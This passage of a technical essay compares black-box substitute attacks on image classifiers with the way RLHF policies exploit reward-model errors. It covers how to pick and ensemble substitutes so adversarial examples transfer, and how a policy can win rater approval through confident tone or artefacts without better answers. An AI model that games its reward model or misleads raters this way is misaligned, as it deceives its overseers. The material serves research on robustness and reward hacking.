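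### Accuracy and transfer in the 2016 attacks

Papernot and colleagues saw no strong correlation between accuracy and transfer rate among three substitutes for their traffic-sign classifier. Two started from 1,000 pictures and reached 71.42% accuracy, and the third started from 500 and reached 60.12%. Signs altered to fool the third substitute fooled the target about as often as signs altered to fool the other two, or more often. The third had the same layers as one of the others, so a difference in design can't explain the result. But three substitutes with only two accuracy values are too few to rule out a correlation.

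In a larger comparison from the same paper, the researchers trained nine network designs as substitutes for one digit classifier, each for six rounds starting from the same 150 pictures. They altered each pixel by up to 0.4 on the brightness scale. The table adds the number of convolutional layers in each design. These layers apply the same small pattern detector across the whole picture and suit image tasks.

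| Substitute | Convolutional layers | Accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (same design as the target) | 2 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| F | 2 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| G | 2 | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| M | 1 | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| L | 1 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| H | 1 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| I | 0 | 71.25% | 43.48% |
| K | 0 | 70.75% | 54.45% |
| J | 0 | 68.99% | 47.03% |

The paper gives no correlation for these pairs, but the one calculated from its table is about 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Without A, which copies the target's design, it is about 0.81. Both figures are high, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion from the traffic signs.

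The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only nine designs. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.98, or from 0.25 to 0.96 without A. They are not a random sample, however, and most of the correlation comes from whether the substitute has convolutional layers. The three substitutes without them averaged 70.3% accuracy and 48.3% transfer. The five with them, leaving out A, averaged 76.7% and 63.4%. Within those five the correlation is about −0.26, but five points are too few for this to be evidence of a relationship in either direction. Papernot and colleagues attribute the largest loss of transfer to removing all the convolutional layers.

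A substitute of an unsuitable type thus had both lower accuracy and a lower transfer rate, and the attacker could have spotted the problem from its low accuracy. Accuracy was little help in choosing among suitable designs. The choice of design also mattered less when the attacker could alter the picture more, as every design except A then levelled off at a transfer rate between 72.24% and 80.21%. In the attack on MetaMind, the substitute that started from standard test digits was 14 points more accurate than the one that started from trackpad digits, but its transfer rate was only 5.5 points higher.

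### Agreement on ordinary and on altered inputs

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, treated accuracy and fidelity as separate aims for attackers who copy a remote model. They wrote fidelity as a probability:

$$\text{fidelity}_{\mathcal D}=\Pr_{x\sim \mathcal D}\big[F(x)=\tilde O(x)\big].$$

Here $F(x)$ is the substitute's label, $\tilde O(x)$ the target's, and $\mathcal D$ the distribution that supplies the test inputs. Someone who steals a model to get a working classifier cares about accuracy on ordinary inputs, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants adversarial examples cares about fidelity on altered inputs.

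On ordinary inputs, a substitute's accuracy is close to its rate of agreement with the target if the target is rarely wrong. If the target is right on a share $a$ of inputs and the substitute on a share $s$, they must agree on at least $a+s-1$ of the inputs and at most $1-|a-s|$. In one test by Jagielski and colleagues, the target classified 95.75% of small colour photographs correctly, and a substitute trained with 250 queries and additional unlabeled pictures classified 87.98% correctly. Agreement therefore had to be between 83.73% and 92.23%, and the researchers measured 88.79%. This argument does not apply to human raters, whose choices may be wrong much more often.

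It also gives no assurance about altered inputs. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the details of the target's training setup and, in some runs, the same random starting weights and order of training examples. Then they measured agreement on three sets of inputs.

| Test inputs | Same random choices as the target | Different random choices |
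|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniform random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even with the random choices fixed, so that only tiny differences in the processor's arithmetic remained, agreement was 20 points lower on adversarial examples than on ordinary pictures. Copies that perform equally well on a normal test can therefore differ substantially on adversarial examples.

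The researchers crafted these adversarial examples on the target, while a substitute attack crafts them on the substitute. Suppose every altered picture in a substitute attack makes the substitute return the label the attacker chose. A targeted attack then transfers exactly when the target returns the same label, so its transfer rate equals the substitute's fidelity on the altered pictures. An untargeted attack also succeeds when the target returns some other wrong label, so its transfer rate is at least that fidelity. It remains uncertain whether fidelity on ordinary inputs predicts fidelity on altered ones.

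A nearly perfect copy does give more transfer. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of small two-layer networks by finding inputs at which a single hidden unit switches on and measuring how the output's slope changes there. After a further training step to repair errors, the copies gave the same labels as the targets on 99.31% to 100% of test digits, and every adversarial example crafted on the copies transferred. The extraction took between about 600,000 and 4.8 million queries, and the target had to return its raw scores to high precision instead of a label.

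Much cruder copies can also transfer well if the attacker may alter the picture more. Papernot and colleagues trained two substitutes, a neural network and a logistic regression, on the labels of a local logistic-regression classifier. After nine rounds, the neural network matched 82.17% of the classifier's labels and the logistic regression matched 72.00%. When they used the same two types of substitute against Amazon's service, with 6,400 queries, both had transfer rates above 96%, less than half a point apart. If the gap in fidelity was similar at Amazon, those ten points made almost no difference to transfer. Their alterations were three times as large per pixel as those Jagielski and colleagues used on digits, so a better copy could add little.

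Some fidelity is still necessary. Papernot and colleagues also tried support vector machines, which separate classes with flat boundaries, as substitutes for a neural network that sorted digits into ten classes. These substitutes matched only about 12% of the network's labels, barely better than chance, and the researchers did not use them in the attacks.

### Later comparisons of substitutes

Larger studies have since compared substitutes on harder images and with smaller alterations. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. The attacker's substitute is a ready-made model for the same task as the target, and the attacker makes no queries to train it. The study separates undefended models from defended ones, which were trained or modified to resist adversarial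 examples.

Attacks worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49.20 percentage points more than the best defended substitute did on the image dataset CIFAR-10, and by 25.05 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended substitute did better than undefended ones, by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on ImageNet. The robustness of the defended substitute made little difference.

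This is evidence against choosing a substitute by its accuracy. The defended CIFAR-10 models in the study averaged 87.72% accuracy on unaltered pictures and the undefended ones 94.02%, so an attacker facing a defended target should choose from the less accurate group. Fenaux and colleagues did not report how often each substitute agreed with each target, so their results are weaker evidence about fidelity than about accuracy.

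Training the substitute on the target's labels did not overcome such a mismatch in the earlier work either. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with alterations of 0.3 and attacked it through an ordinary substitute. Alterations of that size fooled the substitute 93.55% of the time and the target 1.31% of the time. The substitute had evidently not learned from ordinary queries how the target responds to altered pictures.

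Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, agree about defended targets but not about undefended ones. They adversarially trained a second version of each of 36 network designs, then attacked 16 targets with examples from eight substitutes, four ordinary and four adversarially trained. Adversarially trained targets correctly classified only 13.16% of the examples from adversarially trained substitutes, compared with 48.09% of those from ordinary substitutes. But ordinary targets also did worse on examples from adversarially trained substitutes, with 26.58% accuracy compared with 32.88%.

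The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues allowed alterations four times as large and used a single attack that transfers well between model designs. They also trained all their defended models with one method, while Fenaux and colleagues collected theirs from many research groups. Both results fit the view that a substitute's training affects transfer at least as much as its accuracy does.

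*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) measured closeness more directly, scoring how alike two networks are and comparing the scores with transfer rates between them. The relationship depended on the network's design, and two common families, ResNet and RegNet, showed none. AlexNet, an older design, had some of the highest correlations, but transfer rates from it varied by only 0.07, so knowing the similarity would have helped an attacker little.

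### Does an accurate reward model give a good policy?

Reward models are usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labeled as better. If the labels come from raters, ranking accuracy measures how closely the reward model agrees with them on ordinary answers. Developers want to know whether ranking accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy, since checking a reward model on a fixed set of pairs takes much less compute than training a policy on it.

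Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a different group from the one that studied how RLHF misleads raters, tested this in a simulation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the copy's ranking accuracy with the gold score of the policy it produced. They scaled the result as

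$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the copy, and $\pi^*$ a policy optimised in the same way against the gold model itself. A value of 1 means that the copy served as well as the original, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that training did harm.

The researchers optimised with best-of-$n$ sampling and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, so no weights change. Ranking accuracy correlated with the scaled result at 0.75 under best-of-$n$ and 0.64 under PPO. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 56% of the variation in the scaled result under best-of-$n$ and 41% under PPO (the squared correlations).

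Wen, Lou and colleagues call the correlation of 0.75 weak, which seems too harsh, but reward models of similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models, so they carry less information than 90 independent tests would. The researchers made the reward models differ by reversing labels at random, so the simulation does not include systematic errors, such as raters consistently preferring confident answers.

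Random errors have a predictable effect. Suppose that the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Each extra point of reward-model score then brings on average

$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

points of gold score, and the ranking accuracy works out at $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt d$. At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths is. In such a world accuracy would tell a developer everything, and a higher reward-model score would always mean a better answer on average. The experiments departed from this pattern. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under heavier optimisation, while with another it fell for nearly every copy, including copies of similar accuracy.

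The choice of test pairs affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. Under PPO, the most useful pairs combined an answer the gold model ranked near the top with one from the middle. Under best-of-$n$, pairs from the middle and the bottom worked better. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes among the best answers matter more. Taking the test answers from the model that would become the policy gave no consistent improvement, presumably because that model had not yet changed.

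*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, found a similar difference between best-of-$n$ sampling and RLHF training. In a comparison that covered 113 reward models, its scores strongly predicted performance in best-of-$n$ sampling. In RLHF training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy descended from the same base model, which a score on a fixed set of pairs cannot measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better chatbot. A reward model's vulnerability to particular exploits mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

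Ranking accuracy also ignores the distance between scores. *RewardBench 2* cites a finding by Razin and colleagues (2025) that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers to one prompt affects training as well. A case with two answers shows why. If the policy writes the first with probability $p$, and the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the expected score rises with the log-odds of the first answer at the rate

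$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

A reward model that scores two answers 2 points apart pushes the policy 20 times as hard as one that scores them 0.1 apart, even if both rank the answers correctly. Multiplying every score by the same number would fix a reward model whose scores were too close together by the same factor on every prompt, but not one whose scores were too close together only on some prompts.

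### How a small error can ruin a policy

A reward model can be right on almost all held-out comparisons and still produce a terrible policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues whose subtitle gives the general result, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one available.

Suppose a starting model usually responds to a prompt with a good or ordinary answer, but occasionally with a certain kind of nonsense. The reward model ranks the good and ordinary answers correctly but overrates the nonsense.

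| Answer | Share of the starting model's answers | True quality | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

If a developer draws pairs from the starting model and keeps those that compare two different kinds of answer, the reward model ranks 99.6% of them correctly. However, a policy that maximises the reward model's score writes only nonsense, the worst possible outcome. The danger would be hard to detect with a test set of 1,000 pairs, because only about four would contain nonsense. If disagreement among raters kept measured accuracy near 72%, as with InstructGPT, chance alone would typically move the result by 1.4 percentage points, enough to hide a loss of 0.4 points.

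A KL penalty can prevent the collapse if it is strong enough. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.3$, the policy in this example writes good answers about 92% of the time and nonsense 5% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes nonsense 98% of the time. The policy switches from mostly good answers to mostly nonsense near $\beta=0.16$. That threshold depends on how rare the nonsense answer is, and the developer has probably never seen that answer.

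Lowering the reward model's error rate gives only limited protection against a policy that exploits its errors. If the overrated answers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of what the starting model writes, the error on held-out pairs is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Shifting the policy entirely onto those answers takes a KL divergence of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ from the starting model. Making them ten times rarer cuts the error about tenfold but adds only $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the divergence. Optimisation can still shift the policy onto them if the KL penalty is light enough.

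Best-of-$n$ sampling is safer in this example because it can select only from answers the starting model generates. With $n=16$, the candidates include a nonsense answer about 1.6% of the time and a good answer almost always. This may partly explain why accuracy on fixed pairs predicts best-of-$n$ results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results.

A reward model with low accuracy can also train a good policy. Suppose there are ten equally likely answers, and the reward model puts the best one first but ranks the other nine in reverse order. It gets only 9 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 20%, but a policy that maximises its score always writes the best answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the related point that some ranking errors are harmless in reinforcement learning and others help. Its revised measures, which weight errors by the harm they do to training,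 usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though some of the correlations were still weak.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a toy experiment to show how a reward model loses fidelity during policy training. The policy chooses points on a plane, a known function with many peaks and valleys gives their true reward, and the reward model is a very small neural network. The researchers measured how accurately the reward model ranked pairs drawn from the current policy. Accuracy started high but fell quickly as the policy moved, while the true reward rose and then fell. When they retrained the reward model with more weight on examples that the current policy was likely to produce, its accuracy near that policy recovered. Three such iterations brought the policy close to the best possible result,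 while standard training stalled.

### Which measure each side needs

An attacker needs the substitute to be faithful to the target on altered inputs, and can measure this directly by sending a batch of altered pictures to the target and counting its errors. Papernot and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker could train several substitutes and keep the one with the highest attack success. Agreement with the target on ordinary inputs is useful mainly for rejecting an unsuitable substitute before using queries on that test, and the substitute's accuracy matters to the attacker only as a sign of that agreement.

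A developer needs the reward model to agree with raters on the answers that the current policy writes, especially the highest-scoring ones. With about 310 fresh comparisons, the developer could estimate an agreement rate near 72% to within 5 points, and should compare the result with how often raters agree with one another on the same pairs. Looking for the reward model's worst failures also helps. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a comparison of research on reward models and evaluation metrics, cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations predict a policy's performance better than averages do.

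If a reward model agreed perfectly with raters on the policy's answers, every exploit left in it would also work on the raters. A more faithful reward model therefore gives more transfer, in the sense that a larger share of its remaining exploits works on raters.

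## Why an input found on the substitute works on the target

In the more successful of the two attacks on MetaMind, the substitute misclassified almost a fifth of unaltered digits, yet 84% of the pictures altered to fool it also fooled the target. Two networks can evidently classify many pictures differently and still be fooled by most of the same alterations. Researchers have traced this to the directions in which the networks' outputs change, to regions of input space that both networks get wrong, and to patterns in the training data that both have learned. These explanations are compatible, and the first leads to a formula that also applies to a reward model and a rater.

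### Correlated gradients

Papernot and colleagues altered most of their pictures with the fast gradient sign method. It uses the substitute's loss $\hat\ell$, a number that grows as the substitute becomes less confident of the right label $y$, and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases that loss:

$$x^{*}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \hat\ell(x,y)\big).$$

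If two networks have the same gradient signs at a picture, the method produces the same alteration for both. If their signs are independent, an alteration computed on one network acts as random noise on the other, and Papernot and colleagues would expect it not to transfer.

The test for independence compared the signs for each substitute and its target on the MNIST test pictures, counting how often both networks had a plus sign at the same pixel. If the signs were independent, that frequency would be the product of the two networks' separate frequencies of plus signs. A chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared departures from that product, was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs matched most often at pixels in the middle of the picture, where the digits are, and the match improved as the substitute's training went on.

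The test shows that the signs are related, but a larger statistic does not reliably mean a higher transfer rate. Substitute A, which copied the target's design, had the lowest statistic and the highest transfer rate of the nine. Substitute G had the highest statistic, but its transfer rate was almost 15 points lower than A's. The test also counts only matching signs, without measuring how strongly the target responds to each pixel.

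### How much the target gains from a step

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) takes the strength of the response into account. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the substitute's output and $g_T$ the gradient of the target's, where the output is whatever the optimiser wants to increase: a classifier's loss in an attack, or approval in RLHF. For a short step $\delta$, the target's output changes by about $\delta\cdot g_T$. The step of length $\varepsilon$ that raises the substitute's output most is $\varepsilon\, g_S/\lVert g_S\rVert$, so the target's gain is

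$$\Delta_T\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The gain is the length of the step, times the size of the target's gradient, times the cosine. An attacker who had the target's own gradient would gain $\varepsilon\lVert g_T\rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of that gain which survives the use of a substitute. At a cosine of zero the step does nothing to the target, and at a negative cosine it backfires.

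The researchers tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the substitutes on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets. When a substitute's gradients on unaltered digits were better aligned with the target's, the two models' adversarial perturbations were more alike, and attacks through the substitute did damage closer to that of a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant.

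They also trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model. The complex versions had larger gradients and were easier to fool. The simple versions were better substitutes on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. A simple model's loss changes less when its training set changes, so an attack on it depends less on the particular data it was trained on. The main results held in a second test on Android malware, in which the attacker could only add features to a program. Similarly, a reward model that depended less on the particular comparisons it had seen would presumably have fewer exploits, and a larger share of them would also work on raters.

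The formula assumes that outputs change linearly over the step. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) gives some support for this in image classifiers. The researchers restricted attacks to random subspaces of the input and found that success depended almost entirely on a single quantity that can be derived for a linear classifier. When the Euclidean length of the alteration is limited to $\varepsilon$, that quantity is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\dim V/\dim X}$, where $V$ is the subspace and $X$ is the whole input space. An attack confined to a random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions therefore does about as well as an unconfined attack half as large.

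### An example with three features

Suppose a policy can change three features of an answer: its correctness, how confident it sounds, and a meaningless artefact, such as a stock phrase that happened to occur in many winning answers. Each measure of the answer is a weighted sum of these three features.

| | Correctness | Confident tone | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater approval | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
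| Reward-model score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The weights are the gradients in the formula. The reward model's weights have length $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.6^2+0.4^2}\approx1.15$, so a step of length 1 along them changes the features by about $(0.78,\,0.52,\,0.35)$. This step adds 1.15 to the reward-model score, 1.04 to rater approval and 0.78 to true quality. The gain in rater approval is the length of the rater's weights, 1.12, times the cosine of the angle between the rater's weights and the reward model's, 0.93. Three quarters of that gain comes from a real improvement in quality and the rest from tone.

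If the policy cannot make the answer more correct, perhaps because the underlying model lacks the relevant fact, the best step changes only tone and the artefact, by $(0,\,0.83,\,0.55)$. This step raises the reward-model score by 0.72 and approval by 0.42, but leaves true quality unchanged. If approval works like a Bradley–Terry score, the rater will choose the new answer over the old one about 60% of the time. Quality can also fall while both other measures rise. An answer that is 3 points more confident and 1 point less correct gains 0.9 in score and 0.5 in approval.

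Suppose next that better training data removes the artefact from the reward model, so that its weights become $(0.9,\,0.6,\,0)$. If correctness is still out of reach, the whole step now goes into tone, and approval rises by 0.50 instead of 0.42. The reward model is now closer to the rater, so a step along its weights deceives the rater more. Over the features that the policy can still change, the cosine between the two sets of weights has risen from 0.83 to 1.

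### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

An adversarial step does not have to follow the gradient exactly. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, as long as the input has at least that many dimensions. With $\alpha=0.2$ there are 25 such directions, and a step along any of them achieves a fifth of the gain from an equally long step along the gradient. If that is enough to change the label, all 25 directions are adversarial.

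Tramèr and colleagues used this result to search for adversarial directions in two digit classifiers without convolutional layers. For each picture, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the substitute, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random changes from the space these directions span fooled the substitute 99% of the time and the target 89%. With convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, although random changes from the space they span still fooled the target 63% of the time.

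The same researchers measured how much an image of a digit has to change before each network changes its label. In the adversarial direction, the substitute's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the target's boundary was typically 0.32 from the substitute's. An alteration of length 2 would therefore usually cross both, and the attack allowed a length of 5. This helps explain why larger alterations transfer better, since they go past the substitute's boundary by more than the distance between the two boundaries.

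Some alterations work on several models even though they are calculated from the data alone, without a substitute. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s towards the other class using the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a neural network without convolutional layers, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

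Two models can also be vulnerable to different alterations. In another version of the 3-or-7 task, Tramèr and colleagues edited two central pixels so that they had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. This clue predicts the label perfectly, but a linear classifier cannot use it, while a quadratic one can. Before the edit, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still vulnerable to small alterations, but those that fooled one did not fool the other, because the models now relied on different evidence. The pixel clue resembles the artefact in the three-feature example, except that it does predict the label.

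### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets are full of such evidence. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns a picture into a number. For two classes labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted alteration:

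$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but a change too small for people to notice can make it point to the wrong class. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns both robust and non-robust features.

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues assigned a random class to each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a standard network gave it the assigned class, then relabeled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "ship". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It got 63.3%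 right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing.

In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify real ships and dogs.

If most networks learn these patterns, an alteration that exploits them will transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but the result links transfer to shared features more directly than the gradient tests do.

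On this account, people should resist such alterations because people do not use the patterns, though experiments would have to test whether they resist completely. A reward-model exploit that relied on such patterns would work only on the substitute.

Later work has challenged how real the features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built datasets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three learned from the pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. They scored each kind of feature by its worst result across the four methods, relative to training on unmodified pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307.

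Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. People do not form judgements by fitting a model to comparisons, which is one reason to expect less transfer from reward models to human raters than between two image classifiers.

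*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), by contrast, presents evidence that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which people can see. If that holds for text, an exploit that looks like nonsense might still contain a faint version of something raters respond to.

Another explanation is that transfer comes from how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions overlap and changing one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the most damaging change to an input from these overlaps. The changes found by an ordinary attack had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. Transfer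 between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and they offer it as a complement to explanations based on data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a standard image network. Superposition would explain the correlated gradients, since networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar overlaps, but there is no obvious reason why a person's overlaps should match a reward model's.

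Transfer also depends on where the attacker makes the change. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), changes to an image's pixels transferred between classifiers, but changes to a network's internal activations transferred little or not at all. Classifiers take the same pixels as input but represent them differently in their activations. RLHF meets the condition of a shared input, because the reward model and the rater both evaluate the text that the policy writes.

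### Why targeted attacks transfer less

An untargeted attack has more ways to succeed than a targeted one, because any wrong label counts. Suppose 80% of altered pictures fool a ten-class digit reader and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Each wrong label then comes up about 9% of the time, or about 0.08% with 1,000 classes. Real errors are not spread evenly, and these figures also assume that a targeted attack's push towards its chosen class only confuses the target model.

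The push weakens in transfer because it depends on more details of the substitute. In the linear networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the most efficient way to turn class $j$ into class $k$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the network's internal representation, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions in which the network reads evidence for the two classes. The alteration also changes the evidence for every other class whose direction overlaps with $w_k-w_j$. In a target with different overlaps, the same alteration may help a third class more than class $k$. An untargeted attack would count that as a success, and a targeted attack would count it as a failure.

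*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared untargeted and targeted attacks on large ImageNet networks. Untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, but targeted examples crafted on one network almost never produced the chosen label on another.

Targeted examples can still transfer. The relabeled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues were all targeted examples, and a new network learned the assigned classes from them, so the alterations must have contained patterns specific to those classes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* used the link between robust and non-robust features to craft targeted examples that transferred very well. To get a particular label from the target, an input seems to need features that both the substitute and the target use as evidence for that label.

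### Attacking several substitutes at once

Liu and colleagues also made targeted attacks transfer by optimising each picture against several networks together. When they tested the pictures on a network outside the group, a large proportion produced the chosen label.

The alignment formula explains why this helps. Suppose that every network's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length $c$ and an individual part of length $e$, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Averaging the gradients of $K$ substitutes leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the individual part to $e/\sqrt K$. The cosine between the average and the gradient of a new target is

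$$\cos\theta_K=\frac{c^2}{\sqrt{c^2+e^2/K}\;\sqrt{c^2+e^2}} .$$

With $c=1$ and $e=3$, the cosine is 0.10 for one substitute, 0.18 for four and 0.22 for nine. The cosine cannot exceed 0.32 however many substitutes the attacker adds, because the target has its own individual part.

Small cosines like these are realistic. Liu and colleagues found that their networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another, although the networks' decision boundaries lined up well. This can still fit the account based on gradients, because a typical ImageNet picture consists of about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size have a typical cosine of about 0.003. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.05 would be almost perpendicular, but their cosine would be about 20 times the typical value for random directions. If the target's gradient is large, a cosine of this size can be enough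 to change the label.

Averaging helps only with errors that differ between the substitutes. If all of them share a feature that the target lacks, the average keeps it. More recent results suggest that training method and defenses can be such features. Li and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods, and Fenaux and colleagues found that substitutes work best when they and the target are either all defended or all undefended. An attacker who knows little about the target should therefore do better with a few substitutes of different kinds than with many of the same kind. In RLHF, an ensemble of reward models can average out errors peculiar to each model, but not rater mistakes that all the models learned from the same labels.

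### Raising approval is closer to a targeted attack

The transfer rates against MetaMind, Amazon and Google come from untargeted attacks, in which any misclassification counts as a success. They are the wrong figures to compare with RLHF, because the policy benefits only from mistakes in which the rater approves of an answer more than it deserves. Wrongly rejecting a good answer is also a mistake, but the policy can't exploit it.

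Although a comparison between two answers has only two outcomes, a flawed answer that is losing to a sound one must gain something the rater counts in its favour to win. A digit classifier is easier to fool. It mislabels a picture of a 7 as soon as the evidence for a 7 is gone, because it has to return one of ten labels and nine of them are wrong. Making a flawed answer harder to judge is not enough to make it win. The best the policy can expect from a thoroughly confused rater is a random choice, and a rater who notices that the text is garbled will reject it more firmly.

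This makes targeted transfer rates the better comparison, and Liu and colleagues found that they were close to zero with a single substitute. That result doesn't predict the rate in RLHF, because three differences make transfer easier for the policy. The networks in their study had learned the same task separately, whereas a reward model learns from labels given by the people it stands in for. The policy also isn't limited to imperceptible changes, so it can use features that people see and respond to, such as tone, length and layout. Finally, the policy can win approval with many different answers, while the attacker needs the target to choose one particular class out of a thousand.

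In the three-feature example, the artefact behaves like a typical adversarial alteration, changing the substitute's score but not the rater's judgement. Tone is the feature that transfers. How much of the policy's gain carries over to raters therefore depends on what caused each of the reward model's faults.

### Inherited errors and errors of fitting

A reward model's faults are either inherited from the raters or errors of fitting, meaning weights that the raters' own judgements do not support. In the example, one can calculate both by subtraction:

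$$\underbrace{(1,\,0.5,\,0)-(1,\,0,\,0)}_{\text{inherited}}=(0,\,0.5,\,0),\qquad \underbrace{(0.9,\,0.6,\,0.4)-(1,\,0.5,\,0)}_{\text{fitting}}=(-0.1,\,0.1,\,0.4).$$

The reward model gives tone a weight of 0.6, of which 0.5 is inherited from the human raters and 0.1 is fitting error. An input that exploits the inherited part also works on the raters, but one that exploits the fitting error works only on the reward model.

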